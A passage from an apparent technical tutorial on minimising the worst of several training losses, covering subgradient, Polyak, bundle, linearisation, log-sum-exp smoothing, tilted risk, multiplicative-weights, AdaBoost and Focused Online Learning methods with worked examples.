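Now use the same step size α for K steps and add up these inequalities. The intermediate distances cancel, the final one is not negative, and the first is at most R, so

2α × the sum of [F(w_k) − F*] over the K steps ≤ R² + Kα²G².

The smallest gap cannot exceed the average gap, so the best of the K points is within (R² + Kα²G²)/(2Kα) of the minimum. Setting α = R/(G√K) minimises this bound, giving RG/√K, so (RG/epsilon)² steps are enough to get within epsilon of the minimum.

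This count does not depend directly on N or d, but it grows quickly as the required accuracy increases. By this bound, shrinking the initial uncertainty by a factor of 1,000 takes a million steps (Boyd and Mutapcic, 2008, *Subgradient Methods*). When d is large enough, no method that only combines past subgradients can guarantee much faster convergence for every convex function.

### Which point to report

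The proof's bound applies to the best point found during the run, and the last point can be worse. In the small example, w ends up alternating between two points with a fixed step size of 0.1, and neither is the best point found.

Reporting the average of the points also works. Because F is convex, its value at the average is at most the average of the values F(w_k), so the bound RG/√K also applies there. The average of the two alternating points is exactly 2.5.

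Tracking the best point takes almost no extra computation here, since finding the largest loss already gives F(w_k). A method that evaluates only a sample of the losses does not compute F(w_k), so the average of the points is more convenient to use.

Zamani and Glineur (2023) show in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods* that, with a constant step size of about R/(G√K), reporting the last point weakens the guarantee by a factor of about 5/4 + (log K)/4, or 4.7 after a million steps. They also found a schedule of step sizes that gives the last point the best possible guarantee. The schedule depends on K, and they prove that no single sequence of step sizes is optimal for the last point at every K.

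### Choosing the step size and knowing when to stop

The constant step size in the proof requires knowing R, G and K in advance. Diminishing step sizes such as a/√k, for some constant a, avoid this. They must shrink to zero, but their sum must grow without limit, or w might stop short of the minimum. According to Davenport (2020), the gap shrinks roughly like (log k)/√k with step sizes of a/√k.

If F* is known, we can use the Polyak step size

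α_k = [F(w_k) − F*] / ‖g_k‖².

Devanathan and Boyd (2023), in *Polyak Minorant Method for Convex Optimization*, trace this rule to Boris Polyak's 1963 work on gradient descent. The rule minimises the right-hand side of the distance inequality, with ‖g_k‖ in place of G, and moves w to the nearest point where the tangent equals F*. In the small example, the tangent at w = 2 has value 9 and slope −6, so the rule moves w to 2.458, where the tangent reaches F* = 6.25.

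The method with Polyak steps also needs at most (RG/epsilon)² steps, and it can be run without knowing R or G. It does require the minimum value, which is known when, for example, the losses cannot be negative and some w brings them all to zero. Boyd and Mutapcic tested the rule on the maximum of 100 linear functions of 20 variables and still called it "pretty slow". Linear programming solves the same problem readily.

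Deciding when to stop is harder than with the earlier methods. The length of the subgradient is not a reliable test, because it need not shrink near a kink. Boyd and Mutapcic rearrange the proof to get a lower bound on F*, but the bound requires R and improves very slowly. Boyd tells students that there "really isn't a good stopping criterion", and in practice people usually run the method for a fixed number of steps.

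### Cutting planes and bundles

Kelley's cutting-plane method keeps the subgradients that the subgradient method discards after one step. When the losses are convex, each subgradient gives a tangent that never rises above F, so the maximum of the tangents collected so far approximates F from below. The method minimises this approximation, evaluates F at the resulting point, adds the tangent there and repeats.

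The model's minimum is a lower bound on F*, and the best value of F found so far is an upper bound. The method stops when the two bounds differ by less than epsilon. It must restrict w to a bounded region, because a model consisting of a single sloping tangent has no minimum otherwise.

*Minimization of a One Class of Maximum Functions* (Ismayilov, Büyükköroğlu and Dzhafarov, 2026) applies the same idea to the maximum of finitely or infinitely many linear functions. For a box in d dimensions, the linear program has k + 2d + 1 constraints after k steps. The results for one example with two variables were as follows.

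| step | value of the function | lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.47 | 8.98 |
| 2 | 36.61 | 20.24 |
| 3 | 41.21 | 22.24 |
| 24 | 24.9172766 | 24.9172762 |

The final bounds agree to within a millionth, but F rose in the first steps because minimising the model moved w to the edge of the box. With few tangents, the model gives little information about F far from the points already visited.

Bundle methods keep w closer to those points. The proximal bundle method adds a quadratic penalty on the distance from the current centre. If the new point lowers F enough, it becomes the centre. Otherwise, the method only adds the tangent at the new point to the model. The bundle-level method sets a target value and moves to the nearest point where the model is no higher than the target. Lin and Zhang (2026) point out in *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization I* that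 this is exactly a Polyak step when the model has a single tangent and the target is F*.

Polyak steps can zigzag between two sides of a kink, because each step uses only the loss on its own side. Keeping several tangents avoids much of this zigzagging. Lin and Zhang's theory requires at least as many tangents as there are smooth pieces of F along the path. When F is the worst of several smooth losses, each loss that becomes the largest somewhere on the path can add a piece.

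For general convex Lipschitz functions, the bundle-level method needs order 1/epsilon² steps, like the subgradient method. Lin and Zhang prove a faster rate if F consists of m smooth pieces and exceeds F* by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance to the nearest minimiser. Their accelerated method then needs order m√(L/μ) log(1/epsilon) gradients, where L is the smoothness constant of the pieces. Because of the factor m, this number is large if thousands of training examples each have the largest loss at some parameter values.

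Each bundle step evaluates all N losses and one gradient, then solves a quadratic program with one constraint per stored tangent. Storing B tangents takes about Bd numbers. The bundle-level method also needs a target, but F* is usually unknown. Lin and Zhang compute a certificate that estimates the remaining gap to within a constant factor, and use it to update the target and decide when to stop.

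Another option is the centre-of-gravity method, which evaluates F at the centre of gravity of the region that may still contain the minimum, then uses the tangent there to cut away part of the region. According to Carmon and colleagues, it needs about Nd log(1/epsilon) evaluations, so it improves on the subgradient method only when d is small enough.

### Linearisation

If the gradients of all N losses are available, we can model each loss at the current point instead of relying on old tangents. For smooth losses with constant L, the linearisation method, also called the prox-linear method, chooses w_{k+1} as the u that minimises

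max_i [f_i(w_k) + ∇f_i(w_k) · (u − w_k)] + (L/2)‖u − w_k‖².

Smoothness guarantees that each tangent plus the quadratic term is at least as large as the loss. The model is therefore never below F, and it equals F at w_k. Minimising the model therefore cannot raise F, whereas a subgradient step can, which is the main weakness of subgradient steps.

In the small example L is 2. For a step s from w = 2, the models of the losses on 0, 1 and 5 are

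4 + 4s + s², 1 + 2s + s² and 9 − 6s + s².

These are exactly the losses, (2 + s)², (1 + s)² and (s − 3)². Their maximum is smallest at s = 0.5, so the method reaches w = 2.5 in one step. Any L up to 12 would give the same step, because the tangents to the first and third losses cross at s = 0.5 regardless of L. With L = 20, the step would be only 0.3.

Linearisation also handles points close to a kink. In the valley example, with losses 10 + x + 4y and 10 + x − y, steepest descent failed at (0, 0.01) because it used only the active loss. Linearisation uses both losses. With L = 1, its step is (−1, −0.01), which ends on the valley floor at (−1, 0), one unit further along the valley.

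The difficult part is minimising the model. Its dual looks for non-negative weights p that sum to one and maximise

Σ p_i f_i(w_k) − ‖Σ p_i ∇f_i(w_k)‖²/(2L).

The step is then −(1/L) Σ p_i ∇f_i(w_k). Finding the weights p_i requires solving the same kind of quadratic program as in sequential quadratic programming, with L times the identity matrix in place of H. It has N variables and depends on all N gradients, which together contain Nd numbers. *Efficiency of minimizing compositions of convex functions and smooth maps* (2016) suggests interior-point methods for moderate N and d.

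For larger problems, Carmon and colleagues describe a first-order method that solves each quadratic program accurately enough in time

Nd + √(Nd(N + d)) × GR/epsilon,

ignoring logarithmic factors. With N = d = 1,000 and GR/epsilon = 10,000, the second term is about 450 times the first. A small number of linearisation steps can therefore still mean a great deal of computation.

Matsuda and Yamashita show that, for convex losses, w_k is a minimiser if the step has length zero. In practice the method can stop when the step is short, or when the weights p pass the test for approximate stationarity.

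The basic method needs on the order of LR²/epsilon steps for convex losses. Yurii Nesterov's accelerated form computes the tangents at a point that also depends on earlier steps, and needs only on the order of √(LR²/epsilon). If LR² and RG are both 1 and epsilon is 0.0001, these formulas give 10,000 steps for the basic method, 100 for the accelerated one and 100 million for the subgradient method. The lower bound for subgradient methods does not apply because linearisation uses the gradients of all the losses and the smoothness of each one.

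Matsuda and Yamashita compared several versions on artificial data with 150 groups of 20 observations and 50 parameters. To get within 10⁻⁸ of the minimum, the basic method took 64 steps on average when the groups had similar noise and 77 when their noise differed widely. The accelerated method took 58 and 56 steps respectively. Their own method took between 10 and 15. It estimates the curvature from the change in the gradients over the last step instead of using a worst-case L. In these tests, choosing the step length well saved far more steps than acceleration. They stopped each run by comparing F with a precomputed minimum, so the experiment did not test a practical stopping rule.

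*The multiproximal linearization method for convex composite problems* (2017) gives each loss its own quadratic term, so that one strongly curved loss does not force short steps on all the others. This makes the problem at each step harder to solve, because the quadratic terms then appear in the constraints.

Linearisation can also handle nonconvex losses, since the linearised model is convex even when the losses are not. According to *Verification of Sequential Convex Programming for Parametric Non-convex Optimization* (2025), under certain assumptions the method converges to a nearly stationary point, which may not be a global minimum.

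## What is gained and lost by replacing the maximum with a smooth function?

Linearisation copes with kinks by solving an optimisation problem at every step. We can also remove the kinks by changing the objective. Log-sum-exp smoothing replaces the worst loss F with

F_tau(w) = tau log[exp(f_1(w)/tau) + ... + exp(f_N(w)/tau)],

where the positive number tau is the temperature and log is the natural logarithm. If the individual losses are smooth, so is F_tau, and ordinary gradient methods can minimise it. A high temperature makes F_tau a poor approximation of F, and a low one makes it strongly curved.

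The largest term in the sum is exp(F(w)/tau). The whole sum is at least this term and at most N times it, so taking logarithms and multiplying by tau gives

F(w) ≤ F_tau(w) ≤ F(w) + tau log N.

If k losses are active, the sum is at least k times its largest term, so F_tau exceeds F by at least tau log k. In the small example with tau = 1, F is 6.25 at w = 2.5 and F_tau is 6.95, compared with an upper bound of 7.35.

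### The weights in the gradient

By the chain rule,

∇F_tau(w) = Σ p_i ∇f_i(w), where p_i = exp(f_i(w)/tau) / Σ_j exp(f_j(w)/tau).

The weights are positive and sum to one, and at a minimum of F_tau the weighted gradients sum to zero. Multipliers satisfy these conditions at a minimum of F, except that here inactive losses also get some weight. A loss that is g below the maximum has a weight of at most exp(−g/tau), which tends to zero as tau does. The weights therefore converge to the multipliers if the minimisers of F_tau converge to a minimiser of F that has only one set of multipliers.

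The table shows the minimiser of F_tau in the small example, whose exact multipliers are 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

| tau | minimiser | weights on 0, 1 and 5 | average loss | worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.499 | 0.493, 0.009, 0.498 | 4.92 | 6.26 |
| 10 | 2.315 | 0.345, 0.240, 0.415 | 4.77 | 7.21 |
| 100 | 2.055 | 0.332, 0.322, 0.347 | 4.67 | 8.67 |

As tau grows, the minimiser approaches 2, the mean of the data. For large tau, F_tau is approximately

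tau log N + average loss + (variance of the N losses)/(2 tau).

The first term does not depend on w and the last one vanishes, which leaves the average loss.

Away from a minimum, the weights need not resemble multipliers. The weights depend only on the differences between losses, since p_i/p_j = exp((f_i − f_j)/tau). For two losses to get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first must exceed the second by tau log 9, or about 2.2 tau. The losses that tie at the minimum of F therefore usually differ slightly at the minimum of F_tau.

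### The same function as a maximum over weights

Log-sum-exp smoothing is the same as taking the weights form of the worst loss and adding a reward for spreading the weight:

F_tau(w) = max over p of [Σ p_i f_i(w) − tau Σ p_i log p_i].

The entropy of p, −Σ p_i log p_i, is 0 when one loss has all the weight and log N when all the weights are equal. *A Whole New Ball Game* (Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2023) starts from this form.

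To prove it, let q_i be the weights in the gradient of F_tau. Their definition gives f_i = F_tau + tau log q_i. Substituting this for each f_i turns the expression in brackets into

F_tau(w) − tau Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i).

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. The maximum is therefore F_tau, attained at p = q. F_tau is also convex when the losses are, because the formula expresses it as a maximum of convex functions of w.

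A stationary point of F_tau also passes the earlier test for approximate stationarity with accuracy tau log N, even if the losses are not convex. The weighted gradient is zero at such a point. The term Σ q_i [F(w) − f_i(w)] is at most tau log N because F is at most F_tau, which equals Σ q_i f_i plus tau times the entropy of q, and that entropy is at most log N.

At w = 2.499 in the small example, with the weights for tau = 1, the left-hand side of the test is 0.041. Because the losses are convex, this proves that the worst loss there is at most 0.041 above its minimum. The actual gap is 0.005.

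### The temperature and the number of steps

Suppose we want a worst loss within epsilon of the minimum. Carmon and colleagues set tau = epsilon/(2 log N), so that F_tau exceeds F by at most epsilon/2. Minimising F_tau to within epsilon/2 is then enough. With a thousand losses and epsilon = 0.01, tau is about 0.0007.

Pee and Royset (2011), in *On Solving Large-Scale Finite Minimax Problems using Exponential Smoothing*, give the matrix of second derivatives of F_tau as the weighted average of the losses' own second-derivative matrices plus 1/tau times the weighted covariance of their gradients. With a single parameter, the covariance is the variance of the slopes. In the small example, the curvature at the smoothed minimum is about 4 for tau = 10, 27 for tau = 1 and 2,500 for tau = 0.01. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, which cycled forever on the worst loss, converges for tau =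 10 but not for tau = 1.

If each loss is smooth with constant L and no gradient is longer than G, then F_tau is smooth with constant L + G²/tau. At the chosen temperature this is L + 2G² (log N)/epsilon. Accelerated gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the square root of this constant divided by epsilon. For a starting point at distance R from a minimiser and a small epsilon, that is on the order of

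√(log N) × GR/epsilon.

*Smooth minimization of non-smooth functions* (Nesterov, 2005) introduced smoothing as a way to reduce the number of steps from order 1/epsilon² to order 1/epsilon. As with linearisation, the lower bound for subgradient methods does not apply to smoothing.

With LR² = RG = 1, epsilon = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, the formula gives about 53,000 steps, including the factor of 2 from splitting epsilon in half. The corresponding figures were 100 million for the subgradient method and 100 for accelerated linearisation. Each smoothing step evaluates all N losses and their gradients, as a linearisation step does, but doesn't require solving a quadratic program.

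Beck and Teboulle (2012), in *Smoothing and First Order Methods*, prove that any method whose error on smooth functions falls like 1/k² after k steps can use the smoothed problem to get within epsilon of the original minimum in order 1/epsilon steps. If we fix k beforehand, the temperature that minimises their error bound is proportional to 1/k.

A different smooth function could improve this bound only a little. In *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025) consider every convex function of the N losses whose weights respond no more sharply to changes in the losses than those of log-sum-exp. They measure the response by the total change in the weights relative to the largest change in any loss. If such a function never falls below the maximum, it must exceed it somewhere by at least about 0.81 tau log N when N is large. Since the number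 of steps depends on the square root of this error, a better function could reduce it by at most about 10%. They also construct a function that is slightly better than log-sum-exp whenever N is at least two.

The gradient of the smooth function is harder to estimate from a random sample of losses than the gradient of an average, because every weight depends on all N losses. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) and *Scalable Cox Regression via Grouped Risk Sets and Sharper LogSumExp Rates* (2026) use a modified function whose gradient can be estimated without bias from a sample.

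### Avoiding overflow

Computing F_tau directly from its definition can cause overflow even for modest losses. At w = 2 in the small example, the loss on 5 is 9, so tau = 0.1 requires exp(90). In single precision, exp(x) overflows when x exceeds 88.7, according to *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019). The limit is 11.0 for the 16-bit format fp16 and 710 for double precision.

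The usual fix is to subtract the largest loss first:

F_tau(w) = F(w) + tau log Σ exp([f_i(w) − F(w)]/tau).

The largest exponent is now exactly zero, so its term equals 1, and any terms that may underflow are negligible beside it. The same subtraction works for the weights. Blanchard and colleagues show that it loses essentially no accuracy. They advise against the common shortcut of computing each weight as exp([f_i − F_tau]/tau), because rounding errors in F_tau can become large relative errors in the weights.

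### Lowering the temperature gradually

Starting with a low temperature tau wastes many short steps far from the minimum. For strongly convex losses, Pee and Royset prove that each step of gradient descent with a line search multiplies the remaining gap in F_tau by at most 1 − c tau, for some constant c and any tau up to 1. Halving tau therefore roughly doubles this bound on the number of steps.

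One remedy is to start with a high tau and lower it, using each solution as the next starting point. Pee and Royset report that a fixed tau performs poorly, and that lowering tau by a constant factor at every step, such as halving it, is sensitive to the choice of factor. They instead keep tau high while the method is far from a stationary point and reduce it as the method gets closer. In their tests, this was competitive with sequential quadratic programming and other methods, especially when many losses were nearly active at the solution.

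Losses far below the maximum can be skipped because their weights are negligible. In earlier work, this reduced the number of gradient evaluations by 75%. The skipped losses still need occasional checks, since any of them may become the largest as w changes.

### Powers and quadratic penalties

If the losses cannot be negative, we can replace the maximum with

(f_1^q + ... + f_N^q)^(1/q)

for a large power q. *Solution of minimax problems using equivalent differentiable functions* proposes minimising a sum of high powers or of exponentials, both of which preserve convexity. The sum of powers lies between F^q and N F^q, so the smoothed value is at most N^(1/q) times the worst loss. Getting within 1% for a thousand losses requires a q of about 700.

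Lower powers can still have a large effect. In the small example, squaring the losses before adding them moves the minimiser from 2 to 2.423. Multiplying all the losses by ten does not move the minimiser for a given power q, but log-sum-exp would need a temperature ten times higher to keep the same minimiser. Adding the same constant to every loss leaves the log-sum-exp minimiser unchanged but generally moves the minimiser for powers.

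Another option keeps the maximum over p but replaces the entropy with a quadratic term:

max over p of [Σ p_i f_i(w) + (tau/2)(1 − Σ p_i²)].

*A Smoother Way to Train Structured Prediction Models* (2019) explains that the best p is the point nearest to (f_1/tau, ..., f_N/tau) among all non-negative weights that sum to one. The error is at most tau/2, whatever N is, and losses far enough below the maximum get a weight of exactly zero. In the small example, any tau up to 8 gives weights of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 at w = 2.5, so the minimiser does not move. This requires the two multipliers to be equal, since unequal weights require unequal losses here too.

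The disadvantage of the quadratic penalty is that it can produce far more curvature than entropy when many losses nearly tie. Its 1/tau term multiplies the sum of the squared deviations of the slopes from their mean, taken over all losses with positive weight, whereas the entropy term multiplies only a weighted average of the squared deviations.

*A Computational Framework for Multivariate Convex Regression and its Variants* (2015) compares entropy and quadratic smoothing for a maximum of N linear functions, allowing the same approximation error for each. The bound on curvature for entropy smoothing contains log N and the largest squared entry in the matrix of gradients. The bound for quadratic smoothing contains the largest eigenvalue of that matrix times its transpose, which can grow in proportion to N. The two methods gave similar results in the paper's plots of fitted convex functions.

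### Tilted empirical risk minimisation

So far tau has been a source of error, to be made as small as the solver can handle. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, treat it as part of the model. They minimise

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t f_i(w))],

where t is the tilt. For positive t, this is F_tau with tau = 1/t, minus the constant tau log N, so it has the same minimisers. Its value lies between the average loss and the worst loss.

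For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, they prove that raising a positive t never raises the worst loss at the solution and never lowers the average loss. The table for the small example shows the same pattern. Compared with minimising the average, tau = 10 gives 65% of the reduction in the worst loss that exact minimisation of the worst loss would give, and 40% of the rise in the average. Someone who prefers that compromise has no reason to lower tau further. Minimising the average of the k largest losses is another compromise.

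In their experiments with positive tilts, Li and colleagues chose t from eight values between 0.1 and 200 by comparing results on held-out validation data. The right t depends on the scale of the losses, because doubling every loss has the same effect on the solution as doubling t.

A negative tilt gives large losses less weight, which is the opposite of minimising the worst loss. Li and colleagues used t = −2 to predict the biological activity of chemical compounds after replacing 40% of the training targets with random numbers. The root-mean-square error on clean test data was 1.10, compared with 2.83 for least squares and 1.07 for least squares trained without the corrupted examples.

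The two signs can also be combined. A negative tilt within each group reduces the influence of outliers, while a positive tilt across groups raises the weight of groups with high losses.

In *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021), the solvers took two to three times as long as ordinary training. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) studies how far the tilted loss on a sample can be from the ordinary expected loss over the population, which remains the goal.

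### Bemporad's method for networks with error bounds

In *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, Bemporad (2026) uses smoothing to train small neural networks that replace a known function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. One application is a controller that would otherwise solve an optimisation problem every time it acts. Since the true function can be evaluated at any input, the goal is to make the largest error small over a whole region of inputs instead of over a fixed data set.

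The loss at a training point is the absolute error |e_k|, which is the larger of e_k and −e_k. Bemporad therefore smooths the maximum over both signs:

tau log Σ_k [exp(e_k/tau) + exp(−e_k/tau)].

He adds a small penalty on the size of the parameters and normally uses tau = 0.1. The method starts from an initial set of points and repeats three steps.

1. Fit the network with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature from recent changes in the gradient.
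2. Search the whole region for the input with the largest error, using a global optimiser that needs no derivatives.
3. Evaluate the true function at that input and add the result to the training set.

The loop ends when the largest error is below a target or the allotted rounds run out. The largest error can rise from one round to the next, so Bemporad keeps the network from the best round.

He tested the method on five main problems.

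| problem | inputs | initial + added points | time in seconds | reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian bump | 2 | 100 + 50 | 114 | error plotted only |
| convex region inside a nonconvex one | 2 | 50 + 50 | 53 (polyhedron), 157 (network) | all accepted points lie in the original region |
| pendulum, predicted 0.1 seconds ahead | 3 | 100 + 50 | 152 (angle), 176 (velocity) | largest relative errors of 2.82% and 5.67% |
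| solution of a quadratic program with 162 linear pieces | 2 | 20 + 30 | 158 | error plotted only |
| controller | 4 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 2,233 | largest error of 0.0646 |

For the controller, he also trained the same network on a fixed set of 100,000 random points. The largest error over the region was 0.3989 with mean squared error as the objective and 0.3982 with the smoothed largest error. These runs took only 70 and 79 seconds, but their largest errors were about six times that of the full method. The full method also had the lowest mean squared error, 0.00029 compared with 0.00062 and 0.00053 for these two runs.

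Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the added points. At tau = 0.1, the smoothed objective is close to least squares for this controller. Its derivative with respect to an error e is proportional to sinh(e/tau), which is nearly linear when e is small compared with tau. Even at the final largest error of 0.0646, the derivative is only 7% above the straight line that least squares would give. Guaranteeing that the smoothed objective is within 0.01 of the largest error on the 2,000 training points would require a tau of about 0.001.

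The guarantee comes from the global search after training. If the search finds the true maximum of |e| over the region, no input in the region can have a larger error. If L-BFGS has found a poor network, the bound is still valid but large. Bemporad also fits a second network that estimates how the error varies with the input, then uses another global search to scale this estimate into a bound. That bound is tighter where the approximation is good, but it also assumes that the search finds the true maximum.

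A search that stops early may miss the maximum, and the largest error it has found is then too low to be a bound. Bemporad proves that if the true function and the network are both Lipschitz, enough evaluations bring the search within any tolerance δ of the maximum, but the theorem does not give the number needed. In his experiments, he allows at most 2,000 evaluations per search. An even grid of that size over the controller's four inputs would have fewer than seven values per input. The optimiser concentrates its evaluations where large errors seem likely, but this does not prove that it has found the largest. Bemporad notes that global search scales poorly with the number of inputs, which may limit the method to small problems.

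## How do methods that reweight the losses work?

Reweighting methods carry the weights p over from step to step, whereas log-sum-exp smoothing recomputes them from the current losses. They raise the weights of large losses and, between these updates, adjust the parameters w to lower the weighted average loss. This amounts to repeatedly playing the game behind the weights form. In each round, the p-player chooses weights to raise the weighted loss p_1 f_1(w) + ... + p_N f_N(w), written p · f(w), and the w-player chooses parameters to lower it.

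### The minimax theorem

If the w-player moves first, the p-player's best reply makes the weighted loss equal to F(w), so the best the w-player can do is the smallest worst loss, F*. If the p-player moves first, the outcome is

D(p) = min over w of p · f(w).

Since p · f(w) is never above F(w), D(p) is at most F* for every p. Any choice of weights therefore gives a lower bound on the worst loss.

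The minimax theorem states that for convex losses the largest value of D(p) equals F*, so it doesn't matter which player moves first. If the losses are also smooth and F has a minimiser, the multipliers at that minimiser are weights p with D(p) = F*. This follows from the earlier proof that the first-order condition is sufficient.

In the small example, the w that minimises the weighted loss is the weighted mean of the data, and D(p) is the variance of the data under the weights p.

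| weights on 0, 1 and 5 | best w | D(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 | 4.67 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.84 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

No weights give a variance above 6.25, because the variance is at most the weighted average of the squared distances from 2.5, each of which is at most 6.25. The largest D(p) therefore equals the smallest worst loss.

When w = 2, the p-player does best by putting all the weight on 5. This is a bad choice if the p-player moves first, because w = 5 then brings the weighted loss to zero. A method that always gives all the weight to the current worst loss keeps making this kind of choice.

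### Multiplicative weights

The multiplicative weights update changes the weights more gradually. It starts with equal weights, and after round t it multiplies each weight by the exponential of that round's loss:

p_{t+1,i} = p_{t,i} exp(η f_i(w_t)) / (sum of the same expression over all N losses),

where η > 0 is a step size. After several rounds, p_i is proportional to exp(η × the sum of f_i(w_1), f_i(w_2) and so on). Log-sum-exp smoothing has the same formula with 1/tau in place of η, but uses only the current loss instead of the sum. A loss that has been high for many rounds thus keeps a large weight for a while after it falls.

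Regret measures how well a player did compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. The p-player's average regret over T rounds is

r_p = max_i (1/T) Σ_t f_i(w_t) − (1/T) Σ_t p_t · f(w_t).

If the losses lie between 0 and 1, the update guarantees that r_p is at most (log N)/(ηT) + η/8, whatever the w-player does. To prove this, let S_t be the sum over i of exp(η × the total of f_i over the first t rounds), so that S_0 = N. Round t multiplies this sum by

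Σ_i p_{t,i} exp(η f_i(w_t)) ≤ exp(η p_t · f(w_t) + η²/8).

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the mean exponential of a quantity between 0 and 1. After T rounds,

log S_T ≤ log N + η Σ_t p_t · f(w_t) + η²T/8.

S_T is also at least its largest term, so log S_T is at least η times the largest total loss. Combining the two bounds and dividing by ηT gives the result. The step size η = √(8 (log N)/T) minimises the resulting bound, which makes the average regret at most √((log N)/(2T)).

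### Why small regret is enough

The w-player's average regret is

r_w = (1/T) Σ_t p_t · f(w_t) − min over w of (1/T) Σ_t p_t · f(w).

Let w̄ be the average of w_1, ..., w_T and p̄ the average of the weights. For convex losses,

F(w̄) ≤ max_i (1/T) Σ_t f_i(w_t)
= (1/T) Σ_t p_t · f(w_t) + r_p
= D(p̄) + r_w + r_p
≤ F* + r_w + r_p.

The first line uses convexity, the next two use the definitions of regret, and the last uses the fact that D(p̄) is a lower bound. So the average of the w's is nearly optimal if both players have small average regret. This argument goes back to work by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire in the 1990s, and *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) still starts from it.

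The chain also gives us a stopping test, because F(w̄) − D(p̄) is an upper bound on the remaining gap and we can compute it by solving one weighted training problem.

If the w-player minimises the weighted loss exactly in every round, r_w is at most zero, and (log N)/(2 epsilon²) rounds bring the worst loss within epsilon of its minimum. For a thousand losses and epsilon = 0.01, that is about 35,000 rounds, each requiring a full training run.

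In each round, the w-player can also take a single gradient step on the weighted loss. The calculation for the subgradient method then bounds r_w by RG/√T, with R and G as before. The number of steps is still of order 1/epsilon², so reweighting has an advantage over the subgradient method only because both players can work from random samples instead of evaluating all N losses at every step.

### Why the last round may be useless

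For one parameter w between 0 and 1, with losses f_1 = w and f_2 = 1 − w, the worst loss is smallest at w = 1/2. Suppose the w-player minimises the weighted loss exactly and chooses w = 0 when there is a tie.

With equal weights, every w gives the same weighted loss, and the w-player breaks the tie by choosing w = 0. The losses are then 0 and 1, so f_2 gains weight. The w-player then chooses w = 1, where the losses are 1 and 0, which makes the weights equal again. This cycle repeats, so w alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Each chosen w has a worst loss of 1, but the average of the chosen values after any even number of rounds is 1/2, which is the exact solution.

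Reporting the best point is enough for the subgradient method but would not help here. Finding the best weights would not help either, because with equal weights the weighted loss is the same for every w.

For zero-one losses, a majority vote can replace the average. If the mean error of w_1, ..., w_T on an example is below 1/2, more than half of them classify it correctly, so the majority vote is correct.

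### AdaBoost

AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. Labels and predictions are 1 or −1, and the training examples start with equal weights. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler describe each round in three steps.

1. Train a classifier h_t on the examples with weights p_t.
2. Compute its weighted error e_t and set α_t = ½ log(1/e_t − 1).
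3. Multiply each example's weight by exp(−α_t y_i h_t(x_i)) and rescale the weights to sum to one.

The final prediction is the sign of Σ α_t h_t(x).

The product y_i h_t(x_i) is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a mistake. Step 3 therefore multiplies the weights of the mistakes by exp(2α_t) and leaves the others unchanged, apart from a common factor that cancels in the rescaling. This is the multiplicative weights update for the zero-one loss, with η = 2α_t.

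If the weighted error is 0.2, the weights of the misclassified examples are multiplied by 4. Their total rises from 0.2 to 0.8 before rescaling, and the total for the correctly classified examples stays at 0.8, so each set ends up with half the weight. Every round produces this even split, so the old classifier is no better than a coin toss under the new weights, and the next one has to differ from it.

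Suppose that for any weights, the training step finds a classifier with weighted error at most 1/2 − γ. With a fixed η, the regret bound puts the mean error on every example at or below

1/2 − γ + √((log N)/(2T)).

This is below 1/2 once T exceeds (log N)/(2γ²), and the majority vote then classifies every training example correctly. For a thousand examples and γ = 0.1, 346 rounds are enough. AdaBoost has the same bound but does not need γ as an input, because each round multiplies an upper bound on the fraction of mistakes by 2√(e_t(1 − e_t)), which is at most exp(−2γ²).

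### Focused Online Learning

AdaBoost evaluates each new classifier on all N examples to update the weights. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's Focused Online Learning (FOL) looks at one example per round. It keeps a vector q of N weights and draws examples from an even mixture of q and the uniform distribution:

p_i = q_i/2 + 1/(2N).

FOL draws example i and passes it to an online learner, a method that updates w from one example at a time. FOL then multiplies q_i by exp(η f_i(w)/p_i), where f_i(w) is the loss before the learner's update, and rescales q.

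Dividing by p_i corrects for how often FOL draws example i. If we count the loss of the drawn example as f_i(w)/p_i and all other losses as zero, the expected value of each entry is the true loss. Without the uniform draws, 1/p_i could be enormous for an example with almost no weight. Drawing uniformly half the time keeps p_i at or above 1/(2N), so with losses between 0 and 1 and η = 1/(2N), a single draw multiplies a weight by at most e. With a thousand examples, a loss of 1 multiplies the weight by 1.65 if p_i = 0.001 and by only 1.001 if p_i = 0.5. The uniform draws ignore q, but Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler show that this increases the number of rounds by only a constant factor.

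Rescaling all N weights in every round would cancel the savings. FOL instead stores the unscaled weights in the leaves of a binary tree, where each internal node holds the sum of its two children. To draw from q, it starts at the root and goes left or right with probabilities proportional to the children's values until it reaches a leaf. To change one weight, it adds the difference to that leaf and to every node above it. Both operations take about log₂ N steps, or 20 for a million examples.

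The guarantee requires a mistake bound, which is a number C such that the online learner's total loss is at most C on any sequence of the training examples, however long. This is much stronger than small regret, because the learner's average loss must go to zero even if an adversary picks the examples. The Perceptron, an online method for linear classifiers, has such a bound when some w* separates the classes with margin 1. In that case, C is ‖w*‖² times the largest ‖x_i‖².

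With a mistake bound, the theorem applies when C/T is at most epsilon/8 and T is at least of order N log(N/δ)/epsilon. The method picks k predictors at random from the T rounds, with k of order log(N/δ)/epsilon. With probability at least 1 − δ, their average loss is at most epsilon on every training example.

The proof combines three facts.

- By the mistake bound, the average loss on the drawn examples is at most epsilon/8.
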